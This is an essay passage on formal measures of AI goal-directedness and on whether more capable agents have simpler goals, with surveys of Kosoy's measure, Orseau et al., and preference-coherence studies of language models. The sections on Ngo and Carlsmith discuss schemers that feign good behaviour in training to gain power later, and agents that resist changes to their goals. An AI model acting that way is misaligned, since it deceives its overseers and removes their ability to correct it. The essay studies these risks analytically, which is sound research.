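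The two positions are compatible, since Shah's is about what the theorems imply and Grace's is about which agents are likely to exist. But Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, so someone who can observe only its behavior needs a different reason to reject the twitching robot's utility function.

### Goals as short descriptions

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, suggests judging goal-directedness by description length. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as a maximizer of expected utility. One program for the twitching robot just prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that scores best under a utility function contrived to favor twitching. Both programs make the same predictions,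 but the second is much longer, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

The reply also allows a looser test, in which something counts as having a goal if modeling it that way saves the observer time. For example, it is much quicker to predict a chess program's next move by thinking about how to win than by working through the source code by hand. Shah objected that this test includes too much, since many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, but they don't need to worry that it will take over the world.

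A simpler version of the proposal requires only that a goal-directed agent's policy have a short description, given the environment. The maze robot easily meets this requirement, because its goal and planner are much shorter than its table of arrows. But a policy of always choosing action A has an even shorter description, and hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. An agent with this policy does nothing to ensure it can keep choosing A if something gets in its way. Supporters of the simpler version have considered also requiring robustness, or requiring that the goal concern more than the agent's own output.

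Description length also doesn't measure how hard an agent pursues its goal. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best 10% of its options instead of taking the best one. It is in some respects safer than a maximizer with the same goal, but takes nearly the same number of bits to describe.

The original version deals better with "always choose A", because the shortest program for that policy just prints A and contains no goal. However, no general method can find the shortest program, and programs have no label marking one part as the goal. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair contained the robot's real planner and goal, but relabeled as a habit.

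These tests also differ in what they compare the goal with. Describing the robot by its goal saves nearly 17,000 bits over a lookup table, but may save nothing over the shortest program for the same policy, because that program may consist of the goal and the planner.

### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns the second comparison into a number. The post asks why people seem more like "adaptation executors", creatures that act on a collection of evolved habits, than like utility maximizers, when some utility function fits them anyway. Its answer is an agent's telos:

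telos = behavior complexity + C − utility complexity.

Behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the agent's inputs and memories into actions. Utility complexity is based on the shortest utility function for which those actions are optimal. Any behavior can be wrapped in a utility function that rewards copying it, and the constant C is the length this wrapping adds. The telos therefore can't be negative.

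Every behavior maximizes a utility function that always returns 0, so this measure needs a correction for ties. The post adds specification complexity, the number of bits needed to pick out the actual behavior from all those that are optimal for the same function. For the always-0 function, this is nearly the full complexity of the behavior. For the robot in the open room that chose between moving right and moving down without any pattern, the goal takes about 200 bits. Specifying its choices in 9,801 tied cells adds about 9,800 bits of specification complexity, none of which the goal explains.

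The post gives three examples but doesn't calculate the telos of any of them. A hypothetical AI that maximizes paperclips has an enormous telos, because it can respond to whatever obstacles it meets while its utility function only has to recognize paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost none, because its goal of giving the right answer to each calculation would be as complex as its behavior. Humans are somewhere in the middle.

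The two-sided bound contradicts the paperclip example. If someone builds the AI from a planner and a program that recognizes paperclips, the complexity of its behavior is at most their combined length plus a few bits, whether it works in a warehouse or across a galaxy. If the recognizer is the simplest utility function that fits, the telos is at most about the length of the planner plus C. Responding to many different obstacles makes the AI's behavior more varied without lengthening the program that produces it.

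The proof of the bound does not apply in one case, when the best action is defined using exact algorithmic probability, as it is in the post. Algorithmic probability, introduced by Ray Solomonoff, gives an environment more weight the shorter its program is. No program can compute these probabilities exactly, so no program can serve as the planner. An exactly optimal policy might then be much more complex than its utility function. But an AI that somebody built would have to approximate the probabilities and would make mistakes. A utility function that made all the AI's actions optimal would have to include those mistakes, which could make it much longer than a test for paperclips.

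A commenter questioned whether every behavior has a utility function. Suppose an agent always moves from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. If each move reveals a preference, the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and no ranking of the three states fits these preferences. The post's author answered that the function scores whole histories, including the agent's actions, so it can favor histories in which the agent follows its rule. Whether a behavior has a utility function therefore depends on whether the function may score histories or only states.

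### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, g, compares a goal with the simplest policy that achieves it at least as well as the agent does. For a policy π, it can be written as

g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min C(π′) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. U is a possible utility function for the agent, and ζ is a prior, which represents the agent's initial beliefs about its environment. C measures complexity. The last term is the number of bits by which those beliefs diverge from a standard prior ζ₀ that favors simple environments. A high g means that some simple goal, with reasonable beliefs, is so hard to achieve that every policy that does as well as the agent is complex.

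This formula rules out several contrived explanations. The copying reward is about as complex as the policy, so there is no gap between the two. Contrived beliefs, such as an expectation of disaster after any departure from π, take too many bits to describe. If the goal is 0 everywhere, "always up" achieves it as well as any other policy and takes almost no bits to describe. In the open room, the robot that chooses between tied moves without a pattern scores no higher than one that goes right and then down, because the simpler robot achieves the goal equally well.

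The measure can distinguish a goal from its opposite, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity alone can't do. Suppose we claim that the maze robot hates the exit. In most mazes, the very simple policy "always up" would avoid the exit better than the robot does, so this goal gets no credit. This works because the measure rests on the assumption that an agent is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann would probably call this a normative assumption, since it doesn't come from the behavior.

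If C is plain program length, however, the gap disappears. The instruction "compute the best policy for U and ζ" describes a policy that does at least as well as π, so g can't exceed the planner's length by much. With the map supplied, the maze robot's g would be at most about 3,000, whether the maze had 10,000 cells or a million.

Kosoy's first repair was to charge for computation. She represents a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. Her C is a weighted sum of five costs:

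- the length of the program;
- the size of the circuit, on a logarithmic scale;
- the memory the circuit needs, measured by its depth or by the logarithm of its number of internal states, whichever is larger;
- the time the program takes to build the circuit, also on a logarithmic scale;
- the memory the program needs to build it.

If the circuit is a neural network, the last two costs correspond to training. The logarithms make a brute-force search over n bits cost about as much as storing n bits. To see how a gap can open up, suppose that a goal costs 300 bits and the beliefs 200, and that every successful policy needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of computation, in training or in use. At a price of one bit per doubling, each such policy costs at least 1,000 bits, so g is at least 500. The planner is still short, but running it is now expensive. (The numbers are invented. For most real tasks, nobody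 knows how much computation success requires.)

Kosoy initially thought that the measure needed such penalties, but then noticed that an uncomputable prior also works. Solomonoff's prior, for example, is a mixture of environments that programs can simulate, but no program can compute the mixture. "Compute the best policy for U and ζ" is then no longer a program, so the shortcut disappears. Some policies do so well that no computable policy can match them. Their g is infinite, and Kosoy calls them perfectly goal-directed. The idealized agent AIXI follows one of them.

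### Can a wrapper defeat the measure?

A commenter thought that the copying reward still defeated Kosoy's measure. Wrapping any policy in a reward function adds only a few bits, and recovering the policy from that reward function also seems to add only a few. Any shorter way to write the reward would then give an equally short way to write the policy, so no policy could be much more complex than its reward.

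Kosoy answered that this is true of the copying reward but not of others. A wrapper can turn the copying reward into a policy because that reward already identifies the right action in every situation. A 100-byte test for checkmate doesn't identify the right opening move, since no opening move is checkmate. Choosing one requires working out which moves lead to checkmate many turns later, and that can take far more than the test does. The copying reward is still a possible explanation, but g depends on the explanation that leaves the largest gap.

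Her reply holds only if the measure penalizes computation or uses an uncomputable prior. With plain program length and a computable planner, the commenter's conclusion is correct for every reward function, because the planner acts as a fixed-length wrapper.

### Kosoy's later version

Kosoy revised the measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a survey of her research program, and named it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

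g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum again covers every policy that does at least as well as π. M is a universal computer, and the agent's beliefs are now the Solomonoff prior for M. Unusual beliefs require an unusual computer, so the joint complexity K(U, M) replaces the separate complexity terms for the goal and the beliefs.

For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π), so Kosoy reads it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. For some policies, nearly all the bits contribute. A typical patternless table should score close to zero, although Kosoy's more general claim that random processes are unlikely to produce agents is still a conjecture. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, changing the reference computer changes g only by a constant. An earlier intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter lacks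 this property. For some choices of reference computer, the agent that their measure ranks highest may repeat one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to a permanently terrible outcome.

A program that searched the whole game tree would play perfect chess, but its code is short, so K(π) would limit it to a low g. A commenter extended this point to approximations of AIXI. Such an agent might take a number n that sets how thoroughly it searches, and a very short program can define an astronomically large n. The agent would then pursue its goal extremely well but have a low g. Kosoy agreed, and said that she expects this version of g to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to penalize computation, as her first repair does.

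### Kosoy's answer to Armstrong

Kosoy hopes to show, contrary to Armstrong's conclusion, that the behavior of a sufficiently intelligent agent can reveal what it wants. She conjectured that if a policy has a high enough g under two different explanations, the best policy for either explanation's goal is also nearly the best for the other's. An observer could then help the agent without knowing which explanation was correct. She later wrote that the conjecture's formal statement is probably false, though another version might be true.

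One reader objected that the conjecture wouldn't identify the utility function, because different functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy replied that she doesn't need the function, only behavior that serves it. If the agent is perfect, a helper can copy it. The useful case is an agent with limited computing power, because a helper with more power could pursue the agent's goal better.

In the 2023 version, Kosoy conjectured more exactly that if a policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, the two functions must agree around any history, apart from a change of scale and a constant. A reader pointed out that in Go, the winning strategy should stay the same if a board position that a winning player never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is "obviously false". If we change any utility function to be 0, its lowest value,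 after some action that the agent never takes, the agent still never takes that action. For the same reason, the maze robot could have any number of penalties in cells it never visits.

Kosoy's measure rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, but she has no proof that the explanations it accepts agree with one another. Even a proof for perfect agents would leave out most of the agents whose goals people want to know. She notes that the goal may be recoverable only as g grows without limit, when the agent is already optimal and no helper can improve on it. For a finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better planning.

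### Agents and devices

Kosoy's measure requires the whole policy, and nobody can compute it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a recorded trajectory and a much smaller set of explanations, which makes the calculation feasible. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and by its beliefs and desires. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's move-choosing network reacts directly to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

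Orseau and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation devices and agents. A device maps inputs to outputs directly, while an agent pursues a utility function. They average the probability of the observed actions over all the devices they consider to get M_d, and over all the agents to get M_g. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

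The negative base-2 logarithm of M_d or M_g is the number of bits needed to encode the behavior with that kind of explanation. The difference between the two bit counts is the number of bits that a goal saves, much like the telos margin but for one trajectory.

The test uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It usually takes a best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and the calculation averages over every possible rate of mistakes. A device responds only to the contents of the cell ahead and its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, it can face 24 situations, so there are about 10¹⁴ different devices. The table gives the results in bits.

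| What the triangle does | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Bits saved by a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | −28.1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | −36.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 | 16.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | 49.3 |
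| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | −3.6 |

A saving of 9.9 bits makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The slow route scores even higher than the direct one because a longer trajectory provides more evidence, not because the triangle was more determined on that run. For random movement, both explanations take more than the 200 bits needed to encode each move separately. The method still assigns a 92% probability to a device, because it has no category for "neither".

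For the triangle that changed goals during its run, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Otherwise, the agent explanation would have taken 132.9 bits, more than the device explanation.

The results also depend on which goals the observer considers. The only goals available were the four balloons, though "It wants to avoid walls" might describe the triangle that turns at walls quite well. Agents also had the advantage of knowing the full map, and the calculation added nothing for their planning. The experiment shows that the method gives sensible answers within these limits, but not that wall-following is never goal-directed.

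When Orseau and colleagues consider all computable devices, weighted by program length, they run into the same problem as Kosoy. Some device contains an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. They suggest a prior that also penalizes devices for running time. But this prior doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. As one possible correction, they suggest counting every bit of the goal's description twice. A different correction could reverse the classification in close cases.

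### Is goal-directedness a property of the agent?

Orseau and colleagues accept that their answer depends on the observer's knowledge and biases, and call their definition of agency relative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because any measurement of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

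Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024. By this measure, behavior is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming the agent maximizes that function. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. Rajcic and Søgaard take away the cheese, so that every move is equally good and searching looks the same as wandering. The mouse then scores 0. They point out that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get in that grid, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse can affect its utility then depends on how the modeler describes the outcomes.

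Another problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to keep the cheese from another mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, "Is wanting cheese tomorrow still wanting cheese?" Adding a second mouse complicates this further, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods exist for handling this, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

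They also argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the goals aren't in the networks, because the tasks used different data, and anyone could probably have told the networks apart by running them on examples. Methods that use activations instead of weights may also do better. The classifier in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* used activations to separate models with sparse training signals from models with dense ones.

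Defenders of these measures have several possible answers. Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a system is able to do, and then measure how fully it uses those abilities for a task. This distinguishes a system that lacks a goal from one that is unable to reach it. Description length helps determine how finely to specify a goal. "This brand of cheese" takes more bits than "cheese", so an observer should add the brand only if doing so predicts the mouse's choices better. If the mouse has never faced a choice between brands, the observer can offer it one. Goals that lead to the same choices in every possible test would remain indistinguishable, but the difference wouldn't matter for predicting the mouse.

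Defenders can also accept that the measures depend on a model and use them anyway. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions fit. They would rather drop the search for goals and watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, although they concede that people may use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't cover. Kosoy compares talking about human goals to talking about the sun's center of mass, a concept astronomers find useful even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

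The observer also matters less when the gap is larger. Two observers who use different programming languages could easily reach opposite conclusions about the thermostat, or about a triangle whose goal saves 9.9 bits, but not about an agent whose goal saves a million bits. Kosoy similarly writes that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, but expects the ambiguity to shrink for policies with a very high g.

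## Do more capable agents have simpler goals?

The two-sided bound allows goals to get simpler, get more complex or stay the same as agents become more capable, even if the goals also become easier to attribute. A chess program can improve for decades while its goal remains the same 100-byte test for checkmate. People, however, have goals that no other animal could understand.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

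Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent could care only about paperclips. Bostrom allowed that a very weak agent may be unable to have a very complex goal, because an agent has to be able to represent its goal. For example, a robot with 1,000 bits of memory can't store a patternless reward of 20,000 bits. There is no similar limit on how simple a highly intelligent agent's goals can be. People can easily understand what a cow wants, and a mind as intelligent as ours could have only those wants.

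More capable agents can have a wider range of goals, and nearly all of the added goals are complex, because long descriptions far outnumber short ones. If agents got their goals at random from all those they could represent, more capable agents would usually have more complex goals. But nobody expects goals to arise that way. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that the two are statistically unrelated. If they were, a superintelligence would be as likely as a person to have goals involving phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released.

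### Ngo's argument for simple goals

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that advanced AIs could end up with extremely simple goals. He was reconstructing a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that an AI might fill the universe with "squiggles", tiny molecular patterns of no value to anyone, and he did not claim to endorse the result. The argument has three premises:

1. Greater intelligence requires more compressed representations. Intelligence largely consists of finding patterns, and an agent that has found a scientific law no longer needs to store every observation separately.
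2. The simplest goals resemble squiggle-making. They add up the value of many separate parts, which avoids having to describe how the parts interact, and they apply everywhere. "Make squiggles in this room" is more complicated than "make squiggles", because it needs a definition of a room.
3. The pressure to compress continues until an AI's goals are close to the simplest ones.

The step from the first premise to the third assumes that compression affects goals as well as beliefs. Ngo argues that an agent has to represent its goals somehow, and that representations of goals are not sharply distinct from representations of beliefs. In people, wanting something is often much like believing that it would be good.

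The third premise might hold even though an AI that made squiggles during training would get low rewards. An AI that understood its situation might behave well until people trusted it, whatever it ultimately wanted. Its behavior would then hardly depend on its final goal, so the goal could get simpler without any visible change. Ngo compares this to utilitarians who replace a long list of values, such as honesty and dignity, with pleasure alone. In everyday life they may act much as before, but some would like to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

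One reply is that compressing the description of a goal normally leaves the goal unchanged. Suppose an AI's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers up to 10, and it then learns the concept of an even number. It can now describe its goal more briefly, but the goal is the same. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, K(goal | concepts) has fallen because the concepts have improved, while K(goal) hasn't changed.

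Ngo answers that some goals can't survive a change of concepts. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning the truth, they could keep that exact goal only by keeping a detailed picture of an imaginary flat world. It is more natural to switch to a goal that is simple in the new picture, such as reaching the poles or going into space. This is a good example of a goal that changes, but it starts from a false belief. Ngo thinks the same pressure applies, less strongly, to concepts that are merely messy, such as "air". That is harder to show, because an agent can tolerate a messy concept if it cares about what the concept refers to.

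Another reply is that better concepts also make new goals available. A dog's goals seem more complex than a paramecium's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. Learning new distinctions should produce complex goals as readily as simple ones. The counting argument for patternless tables supports this reply. It holds whatever concepts an agent has, so better concepts can change which goals have short descriptions but can't give most goals short ones.

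In a follow-up, Ngo weakened the first premise, which partly accommodates this. Highly compressed knowledge is slow to use, so an intelligent agent keeps the details as well. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the facts about each animal, but now has a few principles that organize them. Ngo therefore suggests that intelligence makes representations more systematic rather than smaller overall. He expects this to apply to goals too, because an agent with many conflicting goals struggles to act coherently, and settling borderline cases arbitrarily would make its goals much longer. But a systematic goal can still be long, just as a legal code that follows from a short constitution and thousands of particular decisions is long.

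The objection Ngo found most compelling is that agents have a reason to protect their goals. An AI that cares about something complicated would do less for it if it came to care about squiggles instead, so it might resist the change even if resisting made it somewhat less intelligent. When asked for a number, Yudkowsky himself guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would use most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said he had never considered the question, and that it wouldn't shock him if their goals were far more complicated than human ones. His warning requires only that the goals have no value to people.

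### Does training favor simple goals?

Ngo's argument relies on some pressure toward simplicity during training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much this pressure could favor schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. Far more goals could motivate scheming than would make a model sincerely do what its developers want, so if training favors simple goals, there are more schemers' goals for it to select from.

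Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simple". Under rewriting simplicity, a network's algorithm is simpler if it would make a shorter program when rewritten in a language such as Python. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the choice of language. Under parameter simplicity, an algorithm is simpler if it uses fewer of the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simpler just because it is more probable at the outset, as "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. It can't support an argument that simple goals are more probable, because it makes that true by definition. He mostly uses parameter simplicity, because a network that needs fewer parameters for its goal can use the rest to get more reward.

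He then estimates how much a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fool its developers. The goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. A schemer may also need extra parameters to work out when to cooperate and when to defect.

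Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects for simplicity. If the only benefit is 50 spare parameters, the advantage is tiny. But under the usual formalization of Occam's razor, a goal that is 50 bits shorter gets about a quadrillion times as much weight. Carlsmith mentions evidence that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, though he had not looked into it in depth. That evidence is about a network's input-output behavior, so it doesn't settle how training chooses between goals that produce the same behavior.

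If selection for simple goals were very strong, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal even if hydrogen never came up in its training. Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions, partly because they leave out the path by which training changes a model.

These estimates treat the goal as a separate part of the network, which training could replace without changing the model's skills. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness and doubts that real networks work this way. In "messy" goal-directedness, by contrast, an agent's goals, beliefs and skills are mixed together in many local habits. He imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred would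 probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would affect how he handled the animals even when he was trying to be efficient.

Greater capability doesn't clearly favor explicit reasoning about goals over habits. Explicit reasoning helps an agent that faces many environments, but habits are faster in familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts can beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in another market. The two-sided bound still applies to a messy agent's policy, but the goal in the bound is then one that an observer could construct from the agent's behavior, and the network may store nothing that corresponds to it.

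### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Researchers have measured whether more capable language models behave more consistently, which is easier than measuring the complexity of their goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if preferences were random.

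Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

None of this shows that the larger models had simpler goals. The fitted function gives each outcome its own average utility and spread, so it uses 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes. A model could rank all 500 without cycles and still have a ranking with no pattern, which would take about 3,770 bits to describe. A model that always picked the first option listed would follow a very short rule but have no consistent preferences between outcomes. The study comes closest to measuring simplicity when it finds that a logarithmic curve with two parameters often fits how much a model values different quantities of the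 same good.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given outcome and alternative if it chose each stronger version at least as often as every weaker one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

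| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the medium-sized model did best both with and without it. One small dip across seven versions counts as failing the test. A model passes if it rejects all seven every time, so crude preferences can score better than preferences that respond to fine differences.

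*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews this and other evidence and concludes that coherence improves with scale. It also notes that developers now train models directly for consistency, for example by teaching them to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this training rather than from greater capability. Current models still drift from their usual character in long conversations.

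### The "hot mess" experiments

A different approach is to ask whether models make the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have errors that were mostly bias, while a "hot mess" would have errors that were mostly variance.

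They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had considerably higher error-incoherence. (Some questions may simply allow more answers to look plausible after a long chain of reasoning, whichever model is answering.)

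As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The paper also reports a survey of 15 people, in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured people's impressions, not behavior.

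In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that by this definition a rock is perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never makes mistakes could be highly incoherent. The arithmetic supports the objection, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test exactly equals the pass rate. A model that passes 90% of the time has an error of 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A model that always fails scores 0. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

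In one of the experiments, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Every network had the same target, so the target's complexity can't explain this difference in consistency.

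### A simpler rule for taking risks

Newer models seem to follow a simpler rule in at least one kind of decision. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered 15 OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. They treat 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, presumably because the certain amounts were whole numbers and a risk-neutral model could switch from the gamble to the certain amount between 9 and 10.

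They also tested 37 rewordings of the question and 31 versions with irrelevant or uninformative sentences added. GPT-5.6 Sol put the same value on the gamble in all but the most extreme fifth of these variations. They suggest that newer models are more consistent because these models more often just calculate the expected value. In many cases, GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored what the payoff was and whether legal or moral constraints applied.

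"Choose the larger expected amount" is a much shorter rule than a separate attitude to risk for every subject. But the question specified the possible winnings, so the experiment mostly shows how the models turn a given goal into a choice. In the terms used for the maze, the planner may have become simpler, but that is little evidence about the goal. The trend also isn't universal. Claude Opus 5, another leading model in the test, avoided risk more, and its choices depended more on context. The value it put on the gamble shifted by about 0.9 tokens with the wording, and by about 1.5 depending on whether the certain amounts appeared all together or one at a time.

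## Can an observer tell a simple goal from a complex one?

An observer can sometimes prove that an agent's behavior has a simple explanation, but can almost never prove that it has none. To check the claim that the maze robot just wants to reach the exit, we can run the planner on the exit reward and compare the result with the robot's 10,000 arrows. If they all match, the goal and the planner form a program of about 3,200 bits that produces the policy. This proves that a goal this simple is enough to explain the behavior, but not that the robot has this goal, since Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations would match equally well.

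Failing to find a short explanation for a policy doesn't show that none exists, since people may have looked in the wrong places. We can't settle the question by running every program shorter than 10,000 bits to check that none prints the policy. There are nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such programs, too many to run, and even unlimited speed wouldn't help. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones, so we can't always tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will eventually print the policy.

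*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a search for the shortest program that prints a given string. The search runs all the programs for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string. As t grows, this estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true complexity. No procedure can tell when that has happened, because it would make Kolmogorov complexity computable. However large t is, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

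### Chaitin's theorem

Mathematical proof can't get around this problem. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) shows that for any system of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(s) > L for any particular string s. Ordinary axioms are enough to prove, by counting, that nearly all long strings are more complex than L, but they can't prove it about any single string.

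The proof uses a program that goes through every possible proof in order. When it finds a proof that some string s has a complexity greater than L, it prints s and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules for checking proofs and the number L. If everything except L takes 20,000 bits, we can choose L = 21,000, which takes 15 bits to write, so the whole program is 20,015 bits long. Suppose there were a proof that some string has a complexity above 21,000. The program would find such a proof and print the string in it. But then a 20,015-bit program would have printed that string, so the proof would be wrong.

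Chaitin based this on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can define in under a hundred characters". That phrase is under a hundred characters long, yet it seems to define the number. The program avoids the paradox because it looks for a proof of complexity rather than for complexity itself, so the conclusion is only that no such proof exists.

The limit L is surprisingly low. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) reports Chaitin's result that, for one version of the programming language LISP, L is at most 2,359 bits more than the length of a program that encodes the axioms. A programmer Baez consulted guessed a few kilobytes for an ordinary language. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) gives a looser estimate of at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices. If someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results, the complexity of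 the record is almost certainly above 100,000 bits, but no one can prove this from the usual axioms of mathematics.

The same limit applies to goals. By the two-sided bound, a proof that an agent's goal must exceed L + c₂ bits would also prove that its policy exceeds L bits, and no such proof is possible. If L is a few kilobytes, we may be unable to prove that the patternless 20,000-bit table for the maze is as complex as it appears.

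Adding axioms raises the limit. Chaitin shows that about n bits of axioms are enough to determine which strings have a complexity above n. One suitable axiom gives the exact number of programs of up to n bits that eventually stop, but nobody knows how to find that number except when n is tiny, and the resulting proofs would be enormously long.

An observer can still have good evidence without a proof. If we watch someone fill in a table by tossing coins, the counting argument lets us be almost certain that no program much shorter than the table can produce it. But that confidence depends on knowing how the table was made. Someone who sees only the finished table has to make an assumption about that.

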